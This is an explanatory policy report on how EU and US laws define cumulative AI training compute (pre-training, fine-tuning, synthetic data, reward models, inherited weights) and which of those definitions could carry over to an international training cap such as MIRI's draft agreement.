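# Which features of domestic compute definitions carry over to an international training cap

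## What do existing laws use training compute for, and what would a cap use it for?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers perform to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Legislators in the European Union and several US states use it to decide which AI developers must report to a regulator, publish a safety plan or assess their models' risks. A developer whose model passes a set number of operations takes on these duties but may keep training. Some researchers have proposed an international agreement in which states would use the same measure to forbid training beyond a set number of operations.

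Existing statutes already define training compute, so anyone drafting an international training cap would have plenty of legal wording to start from. But legislators wrote those definitions for a lighter purpose. Wording that works well enough when the offence is a missing report may not work when the offence is the training itself, and some features of the definitions would carry over better than others.

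### How training uses arithmetic

A modern AI model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts these parameters by running the model on an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and changing each parameter slightly to narrow the gap. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. Engineers call these steps floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

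For most models the largest part of the count has come from pre-training, in which the developer trains a new model on a huge body of text, images or other data. A rule of thumb gives the total for language models: about six operations for every parameter, for every token of data, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six go into running the model and four into working out the adjustments. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the figure at 3 × 10^24. (Each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24.)

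Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning uses operations both to generate the attempts and to learn from them.

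Two other practices move some of the computation out of the training run. Synthetic data is training data that another AI model has already used operations to produce. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and its training run will look small unless the count includes the larger model's compute.

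Cumulative training compute is the total compute used across all the stages that a law counts. A definition's counting rule specifies which operations to include in that total and how to measure them. Counting rules vary between jurisdictions, so one model can have a different total in each.

### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and a threshold set directly on dangerous abilities would be the natural choice. The difficulty is timing. As MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out, a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model already exists. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.)

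A developer can estimate compute in advance, either by multiplying the planned size of the model by the planned quantity of data, as in the DeepSeek example, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Using the second method, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 if they ran at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers. Compute also combines size and data in one figure, so a law that uses it can catch a small model with a very long training run, which a parameter count would miss, as well as a large model with a short run, which a data count would miss.

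MIRI gives further reasons, adapted from a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues of thresholds for the EU AI Act. Compute roughly tracks capability, and outsiders can in principle verify it by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks cost. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about a hundred million, which keeps universities and small firms well below the US thresholds.

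The same document acknowledges the weaknesses. Better algorithms and better data can produce a more capable model from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, if a threshold took effect two years after it was drafted, a model trained just under it could be as capable as one that would have needed nine times as many operations at the time of drafting. The effects on ability of post-training, and of letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, are less well understood than those of pre-training. There are also still technical ambiguities in how to count operations.

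Training compute is a rough measure of capability, but it may be good enough for deciding who should file a report. MIRI's case for using it in a prohibition relies on the proposed agreement's restrictions on research into better algorithms, because compute tracks capability more closely when algorithms don't improve. None of the domestic instruments below contains such a restriction.

### The instruments so far

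According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first working compute threshold appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The table covers that order and its successors. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" in US texts is shortened to "operations" in the table.

| Instrument | Threshold | Legal effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
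|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models using mainly biological sequence data | Duty to report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Licence needed to export the parameters of unpublished models | Rescission announced May 2025; no enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities | Applicable since August 2025 |
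| Commission guidelines (EU, July 2025) | 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video | Indication that a model is "general-purpose" and within the Act's rules for such models | Non-binding guidance |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish and report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish, report and file ownership details | Signed; in force 1 January 2027 |
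| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish and report, plus yearly independent audits | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish and report, plus independent verification | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish and report, audits, emergency federal powers | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee in September |

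The two older US instruments no longer have any practical effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on taking office. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind its AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, and told its staff not to enforce it. Formally rescinding the rule requires a notice in the Federal Register.

Of the laws that bind developers, only the EU Act and California's SB 53 were in operation in early December 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe its yearly third-party audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts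 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement and the duty to keep a safety framework do not begin until January 2028.

Law firms disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. Wiley sees another unique state standard, noting that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives 15 days. Both readings are fair, because the laws share a threshold but impose different duties. The shared threshold is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because the agreement between the states is probably due partly to copying. Executive Order 14110 had already used that figure in 2023, and New York's March amendment aligned some key definitions with California's.

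Congress has passed no comparable law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 to gather comments before any formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely matched those in state laws. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

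The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the same 10^26 figure. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

### Disclosure trigger, presumption and cap

A disclosure trigger is a threshold above which a developer must report, publish or assess, but may still train. The RAISE Act is typical, and it allows training at any scale. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how it manages such risks, and every three months must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use. The attorney general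 can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The violations Wiley lists are failing to file or report, making false statements, and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

The EU AI Act uses its compute threshold as a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the developer disproves it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk", which carries the heaviest duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer that fails to rebut the presumption takes on more duties but may continue to train.

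A training cap prohibits any run that exceeds the compute limit, even if the developer can show that the model is harmless, unless the treaty provides an exemption. The developer also needs an accurate count before the run starts, or at the latest before it reaches the limit. Under a disclosure law, a developer can often work out the exact total while preparing the model for release.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, shows how these uses differ in practice. A new model trained with that much compute would be at one-twentieth of the state thresholds and create no duty under them. In the EU, it would probably count as general-purpose because it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission guidelines, but it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk because it is at half the 10^25 threshold for that presumption.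 Either of the published treaty drafts would make training it illegal.

Some instruments don't exactly match either use. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted the export of a finished model's parameters but not its training. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The risk triggers this power, while the operation count determines only which models the Act covers.

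### The two published caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the earlier text, sets two thresholds. Miotti wrote it while at Conjecture, an AI company. Each state would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, each state would require developers and users to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States would also ban human-level and superhuman AI regardless of its compute. They would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds, and would negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could enforce the treaty.

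The MIRI draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is much more detailed. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. Its thresholds work as follows:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states prohibit training runs.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, states prohibit post-training, a limit meant chiefly for models that predate the agreement.
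- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a new training run needs approval in advance.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without approval or oversight.

The middle band is already stricter than any disclosure trigger in the table. Before a run begins, the state gives a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Coalition Technical Body can order a pause if the model shows worrying behaviour. It can also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

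To make secret runs difficult, states would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. A group that stayed just under that limit could reach the monitored band in about a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited band.

The drafts differ on models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have openly released many of these, so Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people from using them, and their draft limits only further training. Miotti's Article II also bans possession and use, with no exception for existing systems, so read literally it would outlaw models that people may have already downloaded.

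Scher and colleagues defend a numerical limit partly by pointing to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A number like that avoids disputes over what vaguer language means. They make only a modest case for the particular number. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how many FLOP would produce a dangerous model, and that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. It chooses a low threshold because it considers setting it too high far worse.

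### Where diplomacy stands

No training cap is in force anywhere, and both drafts come from outside government. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty but contains no compute threshold. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can bind states.

The MIRI draft would depend above all on the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council and would each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

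Washington has shown little sign of moving towards a prohibition since then. The White House issued an executive order in June 2026 under which certain developers may share models with the government before release, a scheme the Future of Privacy Forum describes as voluntary. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus remained elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The US government has not yet agreed on a disclosure law for its own companies, so it is probably some way from accepting a cap. This evidence covers only the American side, and an agreement of the kind MIRI proposes would also need China's consent.

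### How settled a definition is

Domestic definitions vary in how firmly they answer a given question, and three grades are useful in sorting them.

A point is **settled by text** if binding law fixes it. The 10^25 figure in Article 51(2) is an example.

A point is **settled by guidance** if only an official interpretation fixes it. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, but only the annex to the Commission guidelines explains how to add it up. The Commission can revise its guidelines without new legislation, and the EU's courts need not follow them.

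A point is **open** if neither law nor official interpretation resolves it. For example, the RAISE Act's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that does not specify how many bits each number must have, although the number of bits affects how much work one operation represents.

Bills, revoked orders and draft treaties settle nothing in this sense, however precise their wording, but negotiators can still borrow their language. The grade matters to a treaty drafter because EU guidance does not bind the United States or China. If negotiators wanted to keep an answer that exists only in guidance, they would have to write it into the treaty or one of its technical annexes, where Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail.

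## Which computing work counts toward the total?

Suppose a developer plans a new model under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. It expects to use 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, 0.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, and 4 × 10^23 to generate synthetic data with an older model of its own. It will keep the data private. If the data generation counts, the total is 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP and the project is illegal. If it doesn't count, the total is 7.7 × 10^23, almost a quarter below the limit.

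The EU's rule gives a higher total because it counts the compute used to generate data. The California and New York laws do not address data generation, and the more natural reading of their wording excludes it. The rules also differ on several smaller items, some of which could determine whether a training run close to the limit exceeds it.

### The wording of the rules

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which computation counts toward the cumulative total. Recital 111 includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, but they create no duties of their own.

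Most of the working rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The Commission chose a general rule because it decided that training methods vary too widely and change too fast for a complete list to be feasible. It also gives examples of work that developers may leave out, but warns that these may change as the technology does. The law firm Orrick, which compares the consultation draft with the final text in *EU Commission* (2025), also expects the guidelines to keep evolving.

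Under the recital, work counts if the developer intended it to improve the model, while under the general rule in the Commission's guidelines, it counts if it actually contributed. A failed experiment can therefore count under the recital but not under the guidelines. A court ruling could bring back some of the work that the Commission leaves out.

The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model presents systemic risk, a developer counts cumulative compute. For other models, including those near the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose status, the developer counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The EU total for the model in the example is therefore 1.17 × 10^24 on the cumulative count and at most 7.7 × 10^23 on the narrower one. An international cap that borrowed the term without choosing one of these counts would have the same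 ambiguity.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires that the quantity of computing power "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, meaning a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words, and neither law lists any exclusions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training alone did not. In legal drafting, "include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so the rule probably sets a minimum.

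The FRONTIER Act's formula is shorter than California's list and leaves more room for dispute. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it counts the original training run and any subsequent "substantial modification". The summary doesn't mention fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer could argue that a light round of either was not substantial.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule has the most detailed American wording. Entry 4E091 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defines "operations" as the mathematical operations used for pre-training and any later training. The definition excludes the collection and curation of training data, but a separate note counts some synthetic data generation.

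The MIRI draft agreement defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by practising against itself), and large-scale searches for good training settings, if those searches update parameters.

The table compares the four approaches. It grades only the EU and state rules.

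| Activity | EU cumulative count | California and New York | Entry 4E091 | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In (settled by text) | In (settled by text) | In | In |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In (settled by guidance) | In (settled by text) | In | In, as separate runs |
| Generating trial answers for reinforcement learning | Probably in (open) | Probably in (open) | Probably in | Probably in |
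| Generating private synthetic data | In (settled by guidance) | Probably out (open) | In above a 10% share | Probably out |
| Generating samples that the developer discards | In (settled by guidance) | Probably out (open) | Unclear | Probably out |
| Generating public synthetic data | Out (settled by guidance) | Probably out (open) | Out | Probably out |
| Collecting and filtering data | Unclear (open) | Probably out (open) | Out | Probably out |
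| Training reward models | Out (settled by guidance) | Unclear (open) | Unclear | In, as separate runs |
| Evaluations | Out (settled by guidance) | Probably out (open) | Probably out | Out |
| Failed experiments | Out (settled by guidance) | Probably out (open) | Probably out | Partly in |
| Recomputed activations | Out (settled by guidance) | Unclear (open) | Probably out | Probably in |

### Pre-training and later training

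Every rule counts pre-training, and no one seriously disputes this, because pre-training directly sets the model's parameters.

The case for counting later training stages is almost as strong. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same parameters as pre-training, and excluding them would give developers a reason to stop pre-training early and call the rest fine-tuning. The California and New York statutes explicitly include both. In the EU, the recital names only fine-tuning of the two, but the general rule in the Commission's guidance also covers reinforcement learning.

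The wording differs on when counting stops. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, so read literally, it excludes training that continues after a model's release. California's phrase "any subsequent" has no such cut-off. The Californian wording is better for a cap because a developer can release a model and then keep training it for months.

MIRI's definitions treat post-training as a separate training run with its own 10^23 limit, and they contain no rule for adding runs together. In the example, pre-training at 7.2 × 10^23 is within the main limit and reinforcement learning at 0.5 × 10^23 is within the post-training limit. Three further post-training runs of 0.9 × 10^23 each would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^24, although no single run would break a limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but the prohibition would not clearly apply. California's sentence would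 close this gap because it adds later training to the original run.

### Trial answers in reinforcement learning

Writing the trial answers for reinforcement learning takes computation even though it changes no parameters. At two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one, writing accounts for roughly a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every answer. If it trains on only one answer in ten, writing's share rises to about 77% (20 operations out of every 26).

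No rule mentions trial answers by name, so whether they count is an open question, but all the wording suggests they should. The Commission's test is whether computing contributes to the model's capabilities, which trial answers do, and they closely resemble private synthetic data. California refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most readers would take to cover the whole procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to account for all steps in the training process. MIRI's mention of self-play also supports counting trial answers, because practice games are themselves trial outputs.

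The EU's narrower count is harder to apply. A model's trial answer leads to a parameter update, but it's debatable whether generating that answer "directly" contributes to the update.

Counting the discarded answers makes little difference in the example, because a quarter of 0.5 × 10^23 is about 1.3 × 10^22, or just over 1% of the cap. But a developer that used most of its compute on reinforcement learning and discarded most of the answers could cut its reported total severalfold by leaving them out.

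### Synthetic data

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the computation used to generate it, including the samples it discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to obtain those 10. Recital 111 also mentions synthetic data generation, so this rule has stronger support than most points that are formally settled by guidance.

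Some industry lobbyists have asked the Commission to remove this requirement, arguing that a generated dataset is unlikely to be used in full in the final training mixture. The Commission's example largely rebuts that argument, because the discarded samples are useful in selecting which ones to keep. A better objection is that one dataset can serve several models. The guidelines provide no way to divide the compute used to generate it, so they are most naturally read as counting all of it toward each model. This is reasonable under a cap that applies to each model separately, since each one gets the full benefit of the data, though it may look like double counting across a company's accounts.

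Developers may leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. This makes sense for text collected from the web, because the developer often can't tell whether a model wrote a given page and can't find out how much computation it took.

But the exclusion is wider than that reason justifies, because it depends on whether the data is accessible rather than on who generated it. If the developer in the example published its own dataset, its EU total would apparently fall from 1.17 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^23, with no change to the model. A developer knows which data it generated, so a treaty could limit the exclusion to data that unrelated parties produced.

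The state laws do not specify whether computing used to generate training data counts, but they probably exclude it, which gives a total of 7.7 × 10^23. California's sentence lists a training run and later modifications, and preparing a dataset is neither. Legislators could also have copied clear wording from the EU recital, which already named synthetic data, or from the Diffusion Rule, which did so eight months before California enacted SB 53. Still, the word "include" leaves room to argue that a model trained on another model's output was "trained using" the computing power that produced that output.

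Not all American texts have this gap. Under entry 4E091, an exporter counts data generation if more than 10% of the training operations involve unpublished data from a single generating model. Different versions of a model count as the same model. If the generating model is unpublished, the exporter also adds the operations used to train it, which is a matter of inheritance between models. Apart from that addition, the result depends on how much of the generated data the developer keeps.

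Suppose the new model has 40 billion parameters and trains on 3 trillion tokens, which takes the 7.2 × 10^23 operations in the example. The developer's older model has 100 billion parameters and generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^23 operations. If the developer keeps 1 trillion of those tokens for training, about 31% of the new model's training operations use them, and the generation counts. But the note refers to the operations used to generate "the data", which could mean only the data used in training. In that case, the developer adds half the generation operations, or 2 × 10^23, and the total is 9.7 × 10^23, just under the cap. If the operations used to generate the discarded half count too, the total is again 1.17 × 10^24.

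If the developer filters more strictly and keeps only 200 billion tokens, it uses just as much compute for generation and may get better data. But only about 6% of training now uses that data, so none of the generation compute counts and the total drops to 7.7 × 10^23. A developer could get the same result by using many unrelated models and keeping each one's share of the training data below 10%. The Bureau probably intended the threshold to spare exporters from tracing small amounts of data. That is reasonable for an export licence, but under a cap it would leave out heavily filtered data, which takes the most generation compute per token kept.

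### Whether the MIRI wording covers data generation

MIRI's definition probably doesn't cover using an older model to generate a dataset for a new one, because that step doesn't optimise either model's parameters. The older model's parameters stay fixed, and the new model may not exist yet.

"Any computational process" is broad enough that it could instead be read to include generating training data. A developer might generate data, train on it, generate more with the improved model and repeat. An inspector could fairly treat that loop as one process, much like self-play. The argument is weaker for a dataset that the developer finished before training began.

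The draft's separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models also counts against the broad reading. It expressly lists data generation and data curation, so the drafters evidently had data generation in mind, but they left it out of the definition of a training run. A state defending its developer would argue that they omitted it deliberately.

The rest of MIRI's agreement would make this gap less dangerous. At the scale of the example, the developer would normally generate the data in a declared and monitored facility, and inspectors would have access to it before approving the new run, so they would probably know about the 4 × 10^23 operations. But refusing approval would be a matter of judgement, because the run would not clearly exceed the legal limit. Adding a few words to the definition to include data generation would fix this.

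### Collecting and filtering data

Developers often run a small model over a huge collection of web pages to decide which are worth keeping. Entry 4E091 excludes this filtering as curation. The Commission doesn't mention filtering, but its general rule seems to count it, since better data makes a more capable model. This would be awkward for developers, who may filter a collection once and reuse it for years.

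The line between curation and generation can also be unclear. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, which a developer could describe as cleaning existing data and a regulator could describe as writing new text. Under 4E091, the label could decide whether the operations count. A treaty could treat the work as generation whenever a model's output enters the training data, so that rewriting a page would be generation but scoring it would be curation.

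### Reward models

The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train auxiliary reward models and value functions. A reward model predicts how well a person would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to guide reinforcement learning. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends.

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models. The exclusion doesn't follow from its general rule, because a good reward model clearly helps make the main model more capable. The best explanation may be that an auxiliary model is a tool and not part of the finished product. But the exclusion applies even when the same model serves as both the auxiliary and the main model. Training the auxiliary function then changes the main model's parameters, and the Commission says developers should always include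 compute that does this. It doesn't explain which of these conflicting instructions prevails.

The exclusion covers training a reward model but not running it. Using the model to score millions of trial answers takes computation, which should count toward the total under the general rule.

The American texts leave both points unresolved. Training a reward model could well be computing "for" reinforcement learning in California's sense. Under MIRI's definition it would be a training run, because the reward model is an AI with its own parameters, but the run's operations would not clearly count toward the main model's total.

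### Evaluations and failed experiments

The Commission doesn't count "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These tests measure what a model can do without making it more capable. The state laws don't mention evaluations, but few people would describe testing a finished model as training it.

Because of the word "purely", the exclusion may not apply to testing that helps shape the finished product. For example, a developer may train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, or train a model on the attacks that its testers discovered. A treaty should still leave ordinary safety testing out of the count, since a developer close to the cap would otherwise have a reason to do less of it.

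The exclusion for research is broader. Developers may leave out compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it. The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed attempts to generate synthetic data, where the developer discards the results. A practical advantage is that nobody has to divide years of research compute among the later models that benefited.

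This exclusion assumes that a person learns from the runs. But a program searching for training settings may launch hundreds of small runs and pass the best settings to the main run without anyone studying the results. The Commission's wording arguably does not exclude that work. MIRI expressly treats large searches of this kind as training if they update parameters, although it's unclear whether each trial counts as a separate run or as part of a single larger one.

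Failed experiments are also difficult to separate from discarded samples, which do count. In the example, suppose the developer generated its data in ten batches of 0.4 × 10^23 and trained on only one. If it was selecting the best batch, the full 4 × 10^23 counts and the total is 1.17 × 10^24. If the other nine were failed experiments, only one batch counts and the total is 8.1 × 10^23. The computation is the same in both cases, so the total depends only on how the developer describes its purpose, and the guidelines contain no test for checking that description.

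### Recomputed activations

While a model processes an example, it produces intermediate results called activations, which are used again to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers delete some and recompute them when needed.

The Commission excludes these repeated operations, explaining only that their purpose is to save memory. There is a clear case for excluding them, because the finished model is the same either way and counting them would penalise developers with less memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes a similar position less directly. In its note, it asks for the operations required for training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", and its worked example includes no repeated steps. MIRI's definition of FLOP refers to the mathematical operations done, which suggests that repeats count.

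Recomputing every activation repeats the whole forward pass, which adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. In the example, that would raise pre-training from 7.2 × 10^23 to 9.6 × 10^23. With 0.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^24, which is over the cap even without synthetic data. Inspectors' measurements of chip activity will also include the repeated operations unless someone subtracts them.

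### What a treaty could copy, and what needs an annex

Negotiators could copy three inclusions almost unchanged. California's sentence adds the original training run to all later training by the developer. Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation, which California's sentence does not expressly mention. The Commission's rule on discarded samples prevents a developer from counting only the data it kept. All three belong in the treaty's main text because omitting any of them could change whether a model exceeds the cap.

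The existing definitions also cover planned computation. California covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the Commission counts compute that "will contribute" to a model. A cap would need to cover planned computation too.

The Commission's general rule would make a poor prohibition by itself, because two governments could argue indefinitely about whether some computation contributed to a model's capabilities. The rule would work better as the principle a technical body applies when adding new activities to a list.

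That list belongs in an annex, where states could revise it as methods change. It would need to deal with at least these activities:

- **Trial answers:** count all of them, including those the developer never trains on.
- **Reward models:** count the operations used to score answers, and choose a single rule for training the auxiliary model, including when it shares parameters with the main one.
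- **Published synthetic data:** leave it out only if someone unconnected with the developer generated it.
- **Filtering:** leave out the scoring and sorting of existing data, but count any text that a model rewrites.
- **Evaluations:** leave out safety testing, but count training on its results.
- **Automated searches:** state whether the trial runs join the main model's total.
- **Recomputed activations:** either choice is workable, provided that every state makes the same one and inspectors can reproduce it.

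Failed experiments are the hardest item to define. A treaty could require developers to register each experiment before running it, and count any unregistered data generation toward the total. A dated record would then replace arguments about the purpose of the work, but developers would have to disclose research plans that they now keep secret.

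## When does a new model inherit the compute of an older one?

Developers often build a new model from an old one. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and MIRI estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of that is V3's pre-training, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the further training counted toward R1's total, that total would be roughly 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below a 10^24 FLOP cap that V3 alone exceeds.

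A training cap needs a rule for when a new model inherits the compute of an older one. Without one, a developer near the limit could stop training and sell the parameters to another firm, which could continue training with a fresh allowance. But if a model inherited the compute of every model it had learned anything from, hardly any new model would be legal.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for 40 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. Three unconnected firms then modify it in turn, each starting from the parameters the previous firm published and using 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The final model took 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is over the cap, although no single firm used more than 6 × 10^23.

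*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training. If only pre-training counts, the final model's compute stays at 6 × 10^23 however many firms train it further. The EU, California and New York rules all count later training in some form, but they differ on whose training counts.

### One model from pre-training onwards

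The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that developers work in loops, and that techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where a model stops. It therefore defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, meaning the foundational run that builds its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, before or after release, and so does work that another firm does on the provider's behalf. ("Provider" is the EU Act's word for the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market.)

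Under this rule, V3 and R1 would be one model, and a company couldn't reset its compute count by renaming the model. The rule also narrows a gap in Recital 111, which refers only to activities before deployment. The Commission expects a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold. Only guidance settles this point, so a court could still prefer the recital's wording.

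The lifecycle is tied to the provider, which is a weakness for a treaty. The Commission applies different rules when an unconnected firm modifies the model, and in the example such firms do all the later work.

### Reused and merged weights

Developers can reuse a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, without repeating the training. They can start a new model from an old model's weights (weight initialisation). They can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation.

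Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer combines existing weights or builds on them, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. This is the closest any of the domestic instruments comes to an inheritance rule, and it applies regardless of who did the earlier training. In the example, it gives the correct total of 1.17 × 10^24.

The guidelines do not specify how to count compute when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose two firms each modify the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP base with another 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third firm averages the results. If the base counts once, the merged model's total is 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. If the third firm adds the full history of each parent, the base counts twice and the total is 1.58 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the base once is the better reading, because it was only trained once. Otherwise, a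 developer that averaged ten snapshots from a single run, a common way of smoothing out the result, would report nearly ten times the compute it had used. A treaty could resolve this by counting each training run once.

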